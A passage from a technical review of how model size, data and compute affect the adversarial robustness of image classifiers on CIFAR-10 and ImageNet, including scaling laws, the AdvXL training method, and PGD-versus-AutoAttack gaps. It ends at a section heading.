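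$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The third is a floor, which only better images can lower. Poor images raise the floor and also shrink the second term, since there is less to gain from having more of them. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It worked badly for the worst generator, and they built a more complicated formula that covers it. Neither formula includes the perturbation budget, so both apply only to 8/255.

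For a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million images from the best generator, the loss terms are about 0.064 for model size, 0.109 for data and 0.561 for the floor. The floor is most of the loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality would reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to robust accuracy, on which each 0.01 increase in loss lowers accuracy by about 0.75 points. An infinitely large network trained on the same images would therefore gain just under 5 points, and a WRN-70-16 trained on unlimited images of the same quality would gain about 8.

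The formula agrees well with the earlier comparisons. Going from 36 million parameters to 267 million lowers the first term by 0.039, or about 2.9 points of accuracy, which is in the middle of the range in the table of paired networks. Because the formula adds its terms, it gives the same benefit from size for any amount of data. Size probably matters somewhat more than that when data is plentiful, because the smallest networks could not fit the largest datasets and did worse on them than predicted. Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters with more than 10 million good images, though putting those runs back barely changed the constants.

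### What training costs, and how to divide it

The cost of a training run follows a simple rule:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

The constant is large for two reasons. First, each training image needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes, 21 for the PGD attack (including one on the clean image) and 6 for the TRADES update. Ordinary training needs about 3, so adversarial training here takes nine times as much compute. The usual estimate of eleven times comes from counting every attack step as a full training step, but an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, not the weights. Second, each forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, because a convolution applies the same weights at many positions in the image. The equivalent rule for language models is 6ND.

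The previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 by Wang and colleagues with 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, trained for 2,000 passes of 50,000 images each, or 100 million images in all. At 7822 FLOPs per parameter per image, training its 267 million parameters took about 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs. The same compute would train a network of 79 million parameters on about 340 million images.

Minimising the loss formula with N × D held fixed gives the best split of a compute budget between network size N and number of training images D. The best N grows as FLOPs<sup>0.48</sup> and the best D as FLOPs<sup>0.52</sup>, so with a hundred times the computation, the best network is about nine times larger and trains on about eleven times as many images. These exponents are similar to those in the Chinchilla study of language models, which also recommended growing model and data at about the same rate.

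Bartoldson and colleagues checked the exponents with a second method, reading the best size at each budget directly from the training curves. This gave 0.56 for the network and 0.43 for the data with a good generator, and 0.73 and 0.27 with the worst one. More of the budget should therefore go into the network when the additional images are poor, so researchers without good images could reasonably have concluded that they needed bigger networks.

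### A smaller network with more images

All versions of the analysis implied that the WRN-70-16 by Wang and colleagues was too large for its training budget. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with about the same total computation. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.90 points above the WRN-70-16, which is more than three times its size. Both runs used nearly the same recipe and mixed real CIFAR-10 images with generated ones, but the generated images for WRN-82-8 came from a wider set of generators. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%.

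Trained on the same images, the larger network would still be expected to be more robust, as it was in every pair in the table above. WRN-82-8 did better here because it took less than a third as much computation per image, so the same budget covered over three times as many images. Moderate departures from the ideal size also make little difference. By the formula, a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more computation to match the ideal one, provided the trainer can supply 2.2 times as many images.

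Bartoldson and colleagues increased both model size and training data for their largest run. They trained WRN-94-16, which has 366 million parameters, on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, using about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 2.12 points higher than that of WRN-82-8, with nearly seven times the computation.

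This result also tests the power law of Debenedetti and colleagues. Their largest runs trained a WRN-70-16 on 20 million images, counting repeats, using about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs. WRN-94-16 used 34 times as much computation. Under their law, that increase would raise robust accuracy from 60.14% to only 62.3%, more than 11 points below the actual result. The exponent of 0.01 described their own runs fairly well, but it depended on the shortage of data and on a training recipe whose results fell short of published ones. Still, both studies found small returns to computation. Even with plentiful images, going from WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16 gained about 2.5 points for each tenfold increase in computation.

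### The predicted plateau near 90%

If the generated images were perfect, with an FID of zero, and both N and D grew without limit, only the floor of 0.48 would remain. The line from loss to accuracy is:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$$

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, close to their estimate of how often people label the attacked images correctly. They expect reaching this human level to take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

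The formula extrapolates well over short distances. For the record run, which used nearly six times as much computation as the largest run in the fit, it predicts about 73.7% accuracy under PGD. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, a slightly stronger attack, so the prediction was slightly too low. But 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs is about four billion times the computation of the largest run in the fit. At that budget, the formula prescribes roughly trillions of parameters and tens of trillions of training images, and nobody has tested whether the same curve holds at that scale.

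The estimated plateau depends on the formula. The more complicated version puts the loss floor at 0.52, which the same line converts to an accuracy of 86.8%. With real generators the ceiling is lower still, about 84% for the best one in the study. The line is also reliable only near the data used to fit it. It would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so it must bend somewhere, and the record network's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, far above the 0.48 floor. A floor in the loss also doesn't necessarily mean a floor in the errors, because these networks train with label smoothing, which deliberately leaves some probability on the wrong classes. Their loss would stay above zero even if they labelled every picture correctly.

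The figure of 10<sup>30</sup> is the most fragile. With the published constants, the curve levels off just below the human estimate of 90.46%. If the floor were 0.01 lower, the curve would reach the human level with an enormous but finite amount of compute. Because the curve is nearly flat close to the human level, a tiny change in either moves their crossing point by many powers of ten. The figure is therefore best read as meaning that the human level is far out of reach for this method.

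The slow progress before the plateau is better supported. According to the formula, ten times more computation, divided optimally, removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Better images and better architectures can shift the whole curve. The curve describes wide ResNets trained in one particular way, so it doesn't set a limit for other designs.

### The current record

WRN-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. A modified copy has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. The modification, MeanSparse, adds a component that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An attack adapted to that component lowers the score to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's.

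The best result for an adversarially trained network appears to be 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, from a vision transformer that is not on the list. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained two transformers that divide each picture into patches of 2 × 2 pixels. ViT-B/2 has about a third as many parameters as WRN-70-16, and ViT-L/2 has about the same number. The researchers report a gain of 3.9 points over an older wide ResNet with 71.07%, but the lead over WRN-94-16 is 1.26 points.

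Wu and colleagues changed size and length of training separately:

| Network | Passes of 50,000 images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% |

Roughly tripling the parameters added 0.86 points, and tripling the training added 1.21. Training the large network five times as long added another 2.80. Transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10 before, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on too little data. Their ViT-B/2 reached 56.85% accuracy under PGD-40 when trained on real CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.77% when nine tenths of the images were generated. They also switched to the Lion optimiser, because ViT-B/2 trained badly without it. Lion raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by only 0.11 points, so it does not explain the transformers' lead over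 wide ResNets.

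## ImageNet models up to one billion parameters

An attacker can change 49 times as many numbers in a 224 × 224 ImageNet image as in a CIFAR-10 image, and each training step takes far more compute. Even so, the largest adversarially trained classifiers are ImageNet models, the biggest with about a billion parameters, compared with 366 million for WRN-94-16. The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255 for both training and testing.

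### An early attempt with a weak attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought adversarial training to ImageNet with Inception v3, a convolutional network of about 24 million parameters. They attacked half the images in each batch with a single step as large as the full budget, aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They drew the budget at random for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget were robust only at that budget.

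Larger networks seemed to be much more robust. Under the one-step attack at 4/255, the adversarially trained network classified 74.0% of images correctly, and a deeper version reached 75.7%. Kurakin and colleagues then varied the width of every layer from half to double the usual and measured the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones. This ratio rose steadily with width and was close to 1 at double width.

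The single-step attack was too weak for these figures to be a good measure of robustness. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with several small ones, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 7.5%, barely above the 5.5% of an ordinary network. Wider networks still tended to do better under repeated steps, with some exceptions, but their ratios stayed well below 1. A network trained with FGSM was more accurate on attacked images (87.6%) than on clean ones (76.6%), because FGSM computes its change from the correct label and the network had learned to infer the label from the change.

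Training on multi-step attacks brought no benefit either, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that a benefit might require much larger networks. Size turned out not to be the main obstacle, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, about as large as Inception v3, that reach 33.2% and 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

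### A better recipe at the same size

Singh and colleagues raised these figures considerably with small networks. They first replaced the network's patch layer with a convolutional stem. A standard ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches and converts each patch to features in one operation. The stem instead uses two convolution layers that each halve the resolution and process overlapping regions. For a ViT, which uses 16 × 16 patches, the stem has four such layers. The stem alone added only 0.5 points to ConvNeXt-T (the "tiny" size) and 2.6 to ViT-S ("small"). It helped more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

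Singh and colleagues also started from classifiers already trained on clean images, because adversarial training from random weights is unstable on ImageNet and sometimes fails. This let them use heavy augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for example by blending two of them or pasting part of one into another. When they tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights, training failed.

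The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 as they added each change, for two networks with the convolutional stem.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 passes through the data | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from a clean-trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% |

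The recipe added 11.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and 13.7 to ViT-S without enlarging either network. Training with three attack steps instead of two raised ConvNeXt-T to 50.2%. That beats the 48.9% of RobArch-L, a network designed for robustness, even though ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and RobArch-L has 104 million.

Models with the same architecture can differ widely in robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues list three plain ViT-Bs from different sources at 43.0%, 50.0% and 53.5%, and two Swin-Bs at 48.1% and 56.2%.

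Larger networks scored higher when trained with the same recipe. After 50 passes with two attack steps, ConvNeXt with the stem scored 47.5% at 28.6 million parameters, 52.4% at 50.3 million and 54.4% at 88.8 million. The matching ViTs scored 44.0%, 48.8% and 52.6%. Longer training left the gap between the smallest and largest ConvNeXt almost unchanged, at 6.7 points.

Image resolution also affects robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-B trained at 224 × 224 pixels and tested it at 256 × 256 without retraining. Its robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though the attacker could change about 31% more pixel values. Comparisons of model sizes must therefore also use the same test resolution.

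### How AdvXL made a billion parameters affordable

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much larger ViTs on up to a billion images. Their method, AdvXL, uses a low-compute procedure for most of the training and finishes with a short, compute-intensive stage.

In the first stage, the network trains on shrunken pictures under a weak attack, usually single-step PGD. A ViT with 16 × 16 patches divides a 224 × 224 picture into 196 patches but a 112 × 112 picture into 49, so the smaller picture takes about a quarter of the computation. In the second stage, the network trains on far fewer pictures, at full resolution and with three-step PGD.

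Wang and colleagues tested these shortcuts on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard training set of 1.28 million images. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255:

- Full-size pictures in the first stage gave 54.5%, and pictures shrunk to 112 × 112 gave 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random saves as much computation as shrinking but gave only 46.5%.
- Using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage made no real difference, with results of 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%.
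- In the second stage, one attack step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%.
- Without the second stage, the network trained on shrunken pictures reached only 39.3%.

Web images posed another problem, since they come with captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues used the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, or vectors. Let u<sub>i</sub> be the image network's vector for picture i and v<sub>j</sub> the text encoder's vector for caption j, both scaled to length 1. For each picture in a batch, the loss includes the term:

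$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss with the batch's captions in place of classes, and τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the loss separates the captions. A corresponding term does the reverse, matching each caption to the right image. The attack changes the image to raise the loss, and training adjusts the image network to lower it. The text encoder stays fixed, so it adds little computation.

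Wang and colleagues trained the two largest networks, ViT-H and ViT-g, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Training used 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, counting repeats, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. They estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

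ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and ViT-g reached 71.0%. The previous best was 59.6%, from a Swin-L that Liu and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

### Separating size from data

The gain of 11.4 points over Swin-L came with about five times the parameters, roughly a thousand times as many distinct images, longer training, higher resolution and a different architecture. Wang and colleagues' smaller runs help separate the effects of some of these changes. The table shows one sequence of those runs, with PGD-20 accuracy from the published version of the paper. Every network was also trained on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-21K is a larger labelled set of about 13 million images.

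| Network | Additional data | Pictures seen in the first stage | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 52.5% | |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 54.7% | +2.2 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% | +1.4 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% | +2.2 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% | +2.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% | +7.7 |

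The two increases in network size account for 4.4 of the 15.7 points gained along this path. More varied data and longer training account for the other 11.3.

The benefit of size also depends on the training data. With ImageNet-1K alone, ViT-H scored 54.9%, 0.2 points above ViT-L. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported that ViT-H scored 0.2 points below ViT-L, so the difference is best treated as zero. With ImageNet-21K, ViT-H scored 2.2 points above ViT-L, although it trained on smaller images than ViT-L in the first stage.

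Wang and colleagues report no ViT-B or ViT-L trained on the same 5.12 billion pictures from DataComp-1B, so it is unclear how well a smaller network would have done with the best data. Their ViT-L reached 62.2% with 2.56 billion pictures from LAION-400M, an older and less carefully filtered web collection. That is 7.3 points above the ViT-H, a network about twice as large, trained on ImageNet-1K.

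*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also credits the robustness of AdvXL's two largest networks to large-scale adversarial training and the fixed CLIP text encoder. Its evidence is a comparison with other robust networks, including a ConvNeXt-L, in which each network's features were first mapped to CLIP's. But AdvXL's networks were much larger than the ConvNeXt-L, so the comparison does not rule out size as a cause.

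AdvXL also compared architectures. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points on ImageNet-1K, while ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points with LAION-400M. Wang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's advantage fades with scale, but the second comparison used both larger networks and more data, and ViT-L has about 50% more parameters than ConvNeXt-L. They did not manage to train a Swin Transformer on the shrunken images because its last layers would have had fewer positions than one attention window needs.

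### The size of ViT-H

Wang and colleagues' main comparison gives ViT-H 304 million parameters and ViT-g 1,013 million, which would make ViT-g more than three times as large. The figure for ViT-H is almost certainly a mistake. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, and ViT-H has 32 layers of width 1,280:

$$32 \times 12 \times 1280^2 \approx 629 \text{ million}$$

The remaining parts bring the total to about 632 million. The same calculation for ViT-L, with 24 layers of width 1,024, gives about 302 million, so the 304 million figure probably belongs to ViT-L.

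The paper's computation figures support this. ViT-H and ViT-g were trained on the same images with the same number of attack steps, and ViT-g used 1.60 times as much computation, which matches the ratio of 1,013 million to 632 million parameters. ViT-g therefore scored 1.2 points higher than ViT-H under AutoAttack with 60% more parameters, a larger gain per added parameter than the published parameter counts would give. Both networks classified 83.9% of clean images correctly.

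### What a doubling in size adds

The next table pairs networks that share their training data and most of their recipe. It gives each gain per doubling in parameters, so that steps of different sizes can be compared. The first two rows use Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts with a convolutional stem, the next two use networks by Liu and colleagues, and the rest use networks from AdvXL.

| Step | Additional data | Attack | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
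|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T to S | none | AutoAttack | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S to B | none | AutoAttack | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B to L | none | AutoAttack | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Swin-B to L | none | AutoAttack | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B to L | none | PGD-20 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| ViT-L to H | none | PGD-20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ViT-L to H | ImageNet-21K | PGD-20 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H to g | DataComp-1B | AutoAttack | 1.2 | 1.8 |

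On ImageNet-1K alone, the gain per doubling of parameters falls from 6 points for the smallest networks to almost nothing beyond 300 million parameters. With more data, it recovers to about 2 points, compared with about 1 point on CIFAR-10 between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16.

These rates are rough because most come from one training run per network. An AutoAttack accuracy measured on 5,000 test images also has a standard error of about 0.7 points, though some of this error cancels when two networks are compared on the same images. The architectures differ too, so the decline on ImageNet-1K may partly reflect the ViTs' greater need for training data.

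ViT-g has 5.1 times as many parameters as Swin-L, or 2.4 doublings. At 2 points per doubling, size would explain about 5 of the record's 11.4-point gain. Those 5 points also depend on the additional data, because without it the gain from size had nearly vanished at ViT-H.

Resolution explains some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem that scores 57.7% at its training resolution of 224 × 224 and 59.4% on larger images. Their own ViT-H scored 68.2% under PGD-20 before its final training stage at 336 × 336, and 69.8% under the stronger AutoAttack after that stage.

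### Ordinary networks under other attacks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about size and data. They tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with six groups of black-box attacks. These included random color shifts, geometric masks laid over the picture, added objects, noise and blur, and artistic renderings of the same classes. They recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified pictures that the network gets wrong after the change. With both factors in one fit, the result was:

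$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 12.53 \log_{10} N - 0.46 \log_{10} D$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the success rate by 12.5 points, while increasing the images tenfold lowers it by only 0.5 points. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the success rate using the number of images alone, a tenfold increase appeared to lower it by 3.2 points, but most of that drop came from larger models being trained on more images.

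The effect of data may look small because the fit includes the number of images but not their quality, and the 36 models were trained on very different collections. The best of them, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million curated images. The SigLIP models came close after training on about 155 times as many images from the web. When Zimmerli and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same architecture, more data almost always helped.

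The effect of size does not carry over to attacks that search for the worst change within a budget. The 36 models had ordinary training, which gives almost no protection against such attacks at any size. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that three ordinary CLIP models, with ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g image networks, all scored 0.0% on ImageNet against AutoAttack's two versions of APGD at a budget of just 2/255. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

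### The record in late 2026

AdvXL's ViT-g still appears to have the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, at 71.0%. RobustBench's model tables leave out AdvXL's networks, and their highest figure is 59.68%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drew on RobustBench's top 24 ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven of them were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, their base-size versions or models built on the two large ones, so the list mostly covers networks of 200 million parameters or fewer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) does include both AdvXL networks in its comparison of robust image encoders.

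The closest later result comes from a network trained without ImageNet's labels. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adversarially trained a ViT-H on DataComp-1B, with captions partly written by a model. The network classifies ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names, and it scored 60.0% at 4/255, about level with Swin-L, which was trained on ImageNet itself. Earlier robust CLIP models, made by giving ordinary CLIP networks a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet, reached at most 42.5%. They were about half the size, but their adversarial training also used about a thousandth as many distinct images.

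ViT-g, at 1,013 million parameters, appears to be the largest image classifier that anyone has adversarially trained. *Robustness in Both Domains* applied short adversarial training to CLIP's ViT-H and ViT-g image networks at a budget of 2/255, using a method that Schlarmann and colleagues had already applied to ViT-L. At that budget, the earlier ViT-L scored 47.6%, ViT-H 48.4% and ViT-g only 41.8%. The paper suggests that ViT-g may have done worse because it was trained with smaller batches. It left out the next size up, ViT-bigG, whose image network has about 1.8 billion parameters, for lack of computing power.

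Wang, Xie and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LLaVA, a model of several billion parameters that answers questions about pictures. Its results don't extend the ImageNet comparison, because most of those parameters belong to its language model and LLaVA writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

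## Whether the PGD-to-AutoAttack gap narrows in larger models

On ImageNet, PGD tends to overestimate robustness less in larger networks, but only by about a percentage point, and a change of training recipe can change the overestimate by as much. This matters because several of the ImageNet size comparisons use only PGD-20, since AutoAttack takes so much computation. Those comparisons are still right if PGD overestimates every network's robustness by the same amount, but they understate the benefit of size if it overestimates small networks more.

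### Points and shares

The PGD-to-AutoAttack gap is a network's robust accuracy under PGD minus its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for the same images and budget. It also helps to know what share of the images that survive PGD then fall to AutoAttack:

$$\text{share broken} = \frac{\text{PGD accuracy} - \text{AutoAttack accuracy}}{\text{PGD accuracy}}$$

A ResNet-50 that classifies 387 of 1,000 images correctly under PGD and 341 under AutoAttack has a gap of 4.6 percentage points. AutoAttack breaks 46 of the 387 images that survive PGD, or 11.9%, assuming it also breaks every image that PGD breaks, which should hold for nearly all of them. This share corrects for how many images PGD left to break. A network with 5% accuracy under PGD cannot have a gap above 5 points, even if AutoAttack breaks every remaining image.

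### The ImageNet measurements

The best data come from Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 55 ImageNet networks. Nineteen were adversarially trained, including twelve that they trained themselves using three-step PGD at 4/255. They trained the ResNets for 95 epochs with SGD, and the ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins for 300 epochs with AdamW. Recipes therefore differ between families but are broadly the same within each family.

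They attacked every network on the same 1,000 randomly chosen images from ImageNet's validation set. Their PGD-100 starts from a random point and takes 100 steps of 1/255, and they used the standard version of AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255, and the gap and share calculated from it. The three XCiTs, another type of transformer, came from another group. The parameter counts are from Liu and colleagues and are about 5% below the usual ones.

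| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Gap (points) | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 57 | 49.6% | 46.7% | 2.9 | 5.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 56.9% | 54.3% | 2.6 | 4.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 59.0% | 56.8% | 2.2 | 3.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 | 2.6% |
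| ViT-S | 21 | 47.5% | 43.7% | 3.8 | 8.0% |
| ViT-B | 83 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 | 4.8% |
| Swin-S | 47 | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 | 4.8% |
| Swin-B | 84 | 60.2% | 57.3% | 2.9 | 4.8% |
| Swin-L | 187 | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| XCiT-S | 45 | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 | 6.3% |
| XCiT-M | 80 | 50.2% | 47.0% | 3.2 | 6.4% |
| XCiT-L | 180 | 57.1% | 49.6% | 7.5 | 13.1% |

In the four model families that Liu and colleagues trained, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is smaller for the largest network than for the smallest, and the share of PGD-resistant images that AutoAttack breaks is 40% to 51% lower. PGD therefore understates the gain from size. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, robust accuracy rises by 10.9 points under PGD-100 and 12.6 under AutoAttack. From Swin-S to Swin-L, it rises by 5.5 and 6.7 points, respectively.

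In 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reran these tests of ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L on the same 1,000 images and confirmed both the PGD-100 and the AutoAttack results. But the four networks belong to different families, so the rerun does not test the trend with model size.

### Sampling error

With 1,000 images, a gap of 1.6 points is sixteen images. ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-L differ by ten.

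A robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,000 images, which would swamp every gap in the table. But both attacks ran on the same images, so most of that error cancels. What remains is the error in counting the images that survive PGD and fail under AutoAttack. If they make up a fraction g of the n test images, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(g) = \sqrt{\frac{g\,(1-g)}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.66 points for ResNet-50, where g = 0.046, and 0.53 points for ResNet-152. The gap narrowed by 1.7 points between the two networks, with a standard error of 0.85 if the two counts are treated as independent. From the smallest network to the largest, the gap narrowed by 1.0 ± 0.6 points for ConvNeXt, 1.3 ± 0.8 for ViT and 1.2 ± 0.7 for Swin. Only the ResNet narrowing reaches two standard errors, and it barely does.

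The evidence for narrowing is stronger when the four families are combined. The gap narrows by an average of 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so chance in the selection of images is unlikely to explain it. This calculation understates the uncertainty a little, because all the networks were tested on the same 1,000 images and each size was trained only once. Nobody has measured how much the gap varies between two runs of the same recipe. Testing on all 50,000 validation images would cut the sampling error by a factor of seven but would not reduce the variation between runs.

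Liu and colleagues also attacked the networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the trend mostly disappears there. The gaps are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 points for the three ConvNeXts and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for the Swins. ViT-B still has a smaller gap than ViT-S, 0.7 against 1.5, and the ResNet gaps go from 2.7 to 1.9 and back up to 2.2. This is a weaker test because the gaps are smaller and have less room to narrow.

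### The XCiT problem

The average also leaves out the XCiTs. The gap widens by 0.3 points from XCiT-S to XCiT-M, and counting XCiT as a fifth family lowers the average narrowing to 1.0 points. Using XCiT-L instead of XCiT-M lowers it to 0.1 points, which leaves no trend, so the result depends on whether the XCiT-L figure is reliable.

XCiT-L's reported accuracy of 57.1% under PGD-100 is suspect because its accuracy under FGSM is lower, at 55.7%, which would mean that 100 attack steps did less damage than one. In the benchmark's other eighteen rows, accuracy is at least 2.0 points lower under PGD-100 than under FGSM. Gradient masking could cause such a reversal, but a misprint seems likelier because the same network's PGD-to-AutoAttack gap is only 0.2 points under the ℓ2 attacks. If the digits were swapped and the true figure is 51.7%, the gap between that figure and AutoAttack accuracy would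 be 2.1 points, in line with the other large networks. Only rerunning the attack would settle whether this guess is right.

### The same network trained differently

Factors other than model size also affect the gap. The benchmark includes three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from different sources, with gaps of 4.6, 5.2 and 3.4 points. That 1.8-point range is about as wide as the difference between the gaps of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

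Swin-S allows a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues trained it eight times, changing one ingredient after another. The next table gives the results.

| Swin-S recipe | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50.3% | 48.7% | 1.6 |
| With random image transformations (RandAugment) | 52.0% | 49.7% | 2.3 |
| With blended images (Mixup) as well | 56.8% | 54.9% | 1.9 |
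| With label smoothing as well | 57.9% | 55.4% | 2.5 |
| The same, weight decay 0.01 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 3.0 |
| The same, weight decay 0.05 | 57.7% | 54.4% | 3.3 |
| The same, weight decay 0.1 | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.6 |
| No weight decay, averaged weights | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |

The PGD-to-AutoAttack gap ranges from 1.6 to 3.3 points when network size is held constant. The basic recipe gives Swin-S the same gap as Swin-L, although Swin-S is 13.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. These gaps have the same sampling error as the others, so the order of neighbouring rows means little, but they vary at least as much as the gaps did when size changed.

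Starting weights may also affect the gap. Swin-B has a gap of 2.9 points when trained from scratch and 1.8 points when it starts from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet-21K images. Liu and colleagues remark that pretrained weights let them train a larger network with a manageable amount of computation. If that network was Swin-L, its small gap could be partly due to pretraining.

Studies disagree on whether widening a network narrows the gap. Wide-ResNet-50 has nearly three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. When Liu and colleagues trained both, the wider network had the larger gap, 5.3 points against 4.6. In a pair that Salman and colleagues trained in 2020, the wider network had the smaller gap, 3.5 points against 5.2. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found no clear consensus on how depth and width affect robustness itself, so their effect on the gap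 is probably not simple.

A ResNet-152 with feature denoising, a design by Xie and colleagues that filters the network's internal features, has the benchmark's largest gap, 7.8 points. It scored 48.8% under PGD-100, within a point of the ordinary ResNet-152, but 41.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary network. AutoAttack therefore fooled it on 16% of the images it had classified correctly under PGD-100, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary network.

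The network's training, rather than its filters, may be to blame. It trained at a larger budget, which Liu and colleagues give as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, and it may also have trained against an easier attack. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 at 16/255 with PGD aimed at a random one of the 1,000 classes. Most random classes look nothing like the image. If the denoising network trained in the same way, its training included few attacks aimed at similar classes, which are the ones AutoAttack tries.

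### CIFAR-10, with ten times as many images

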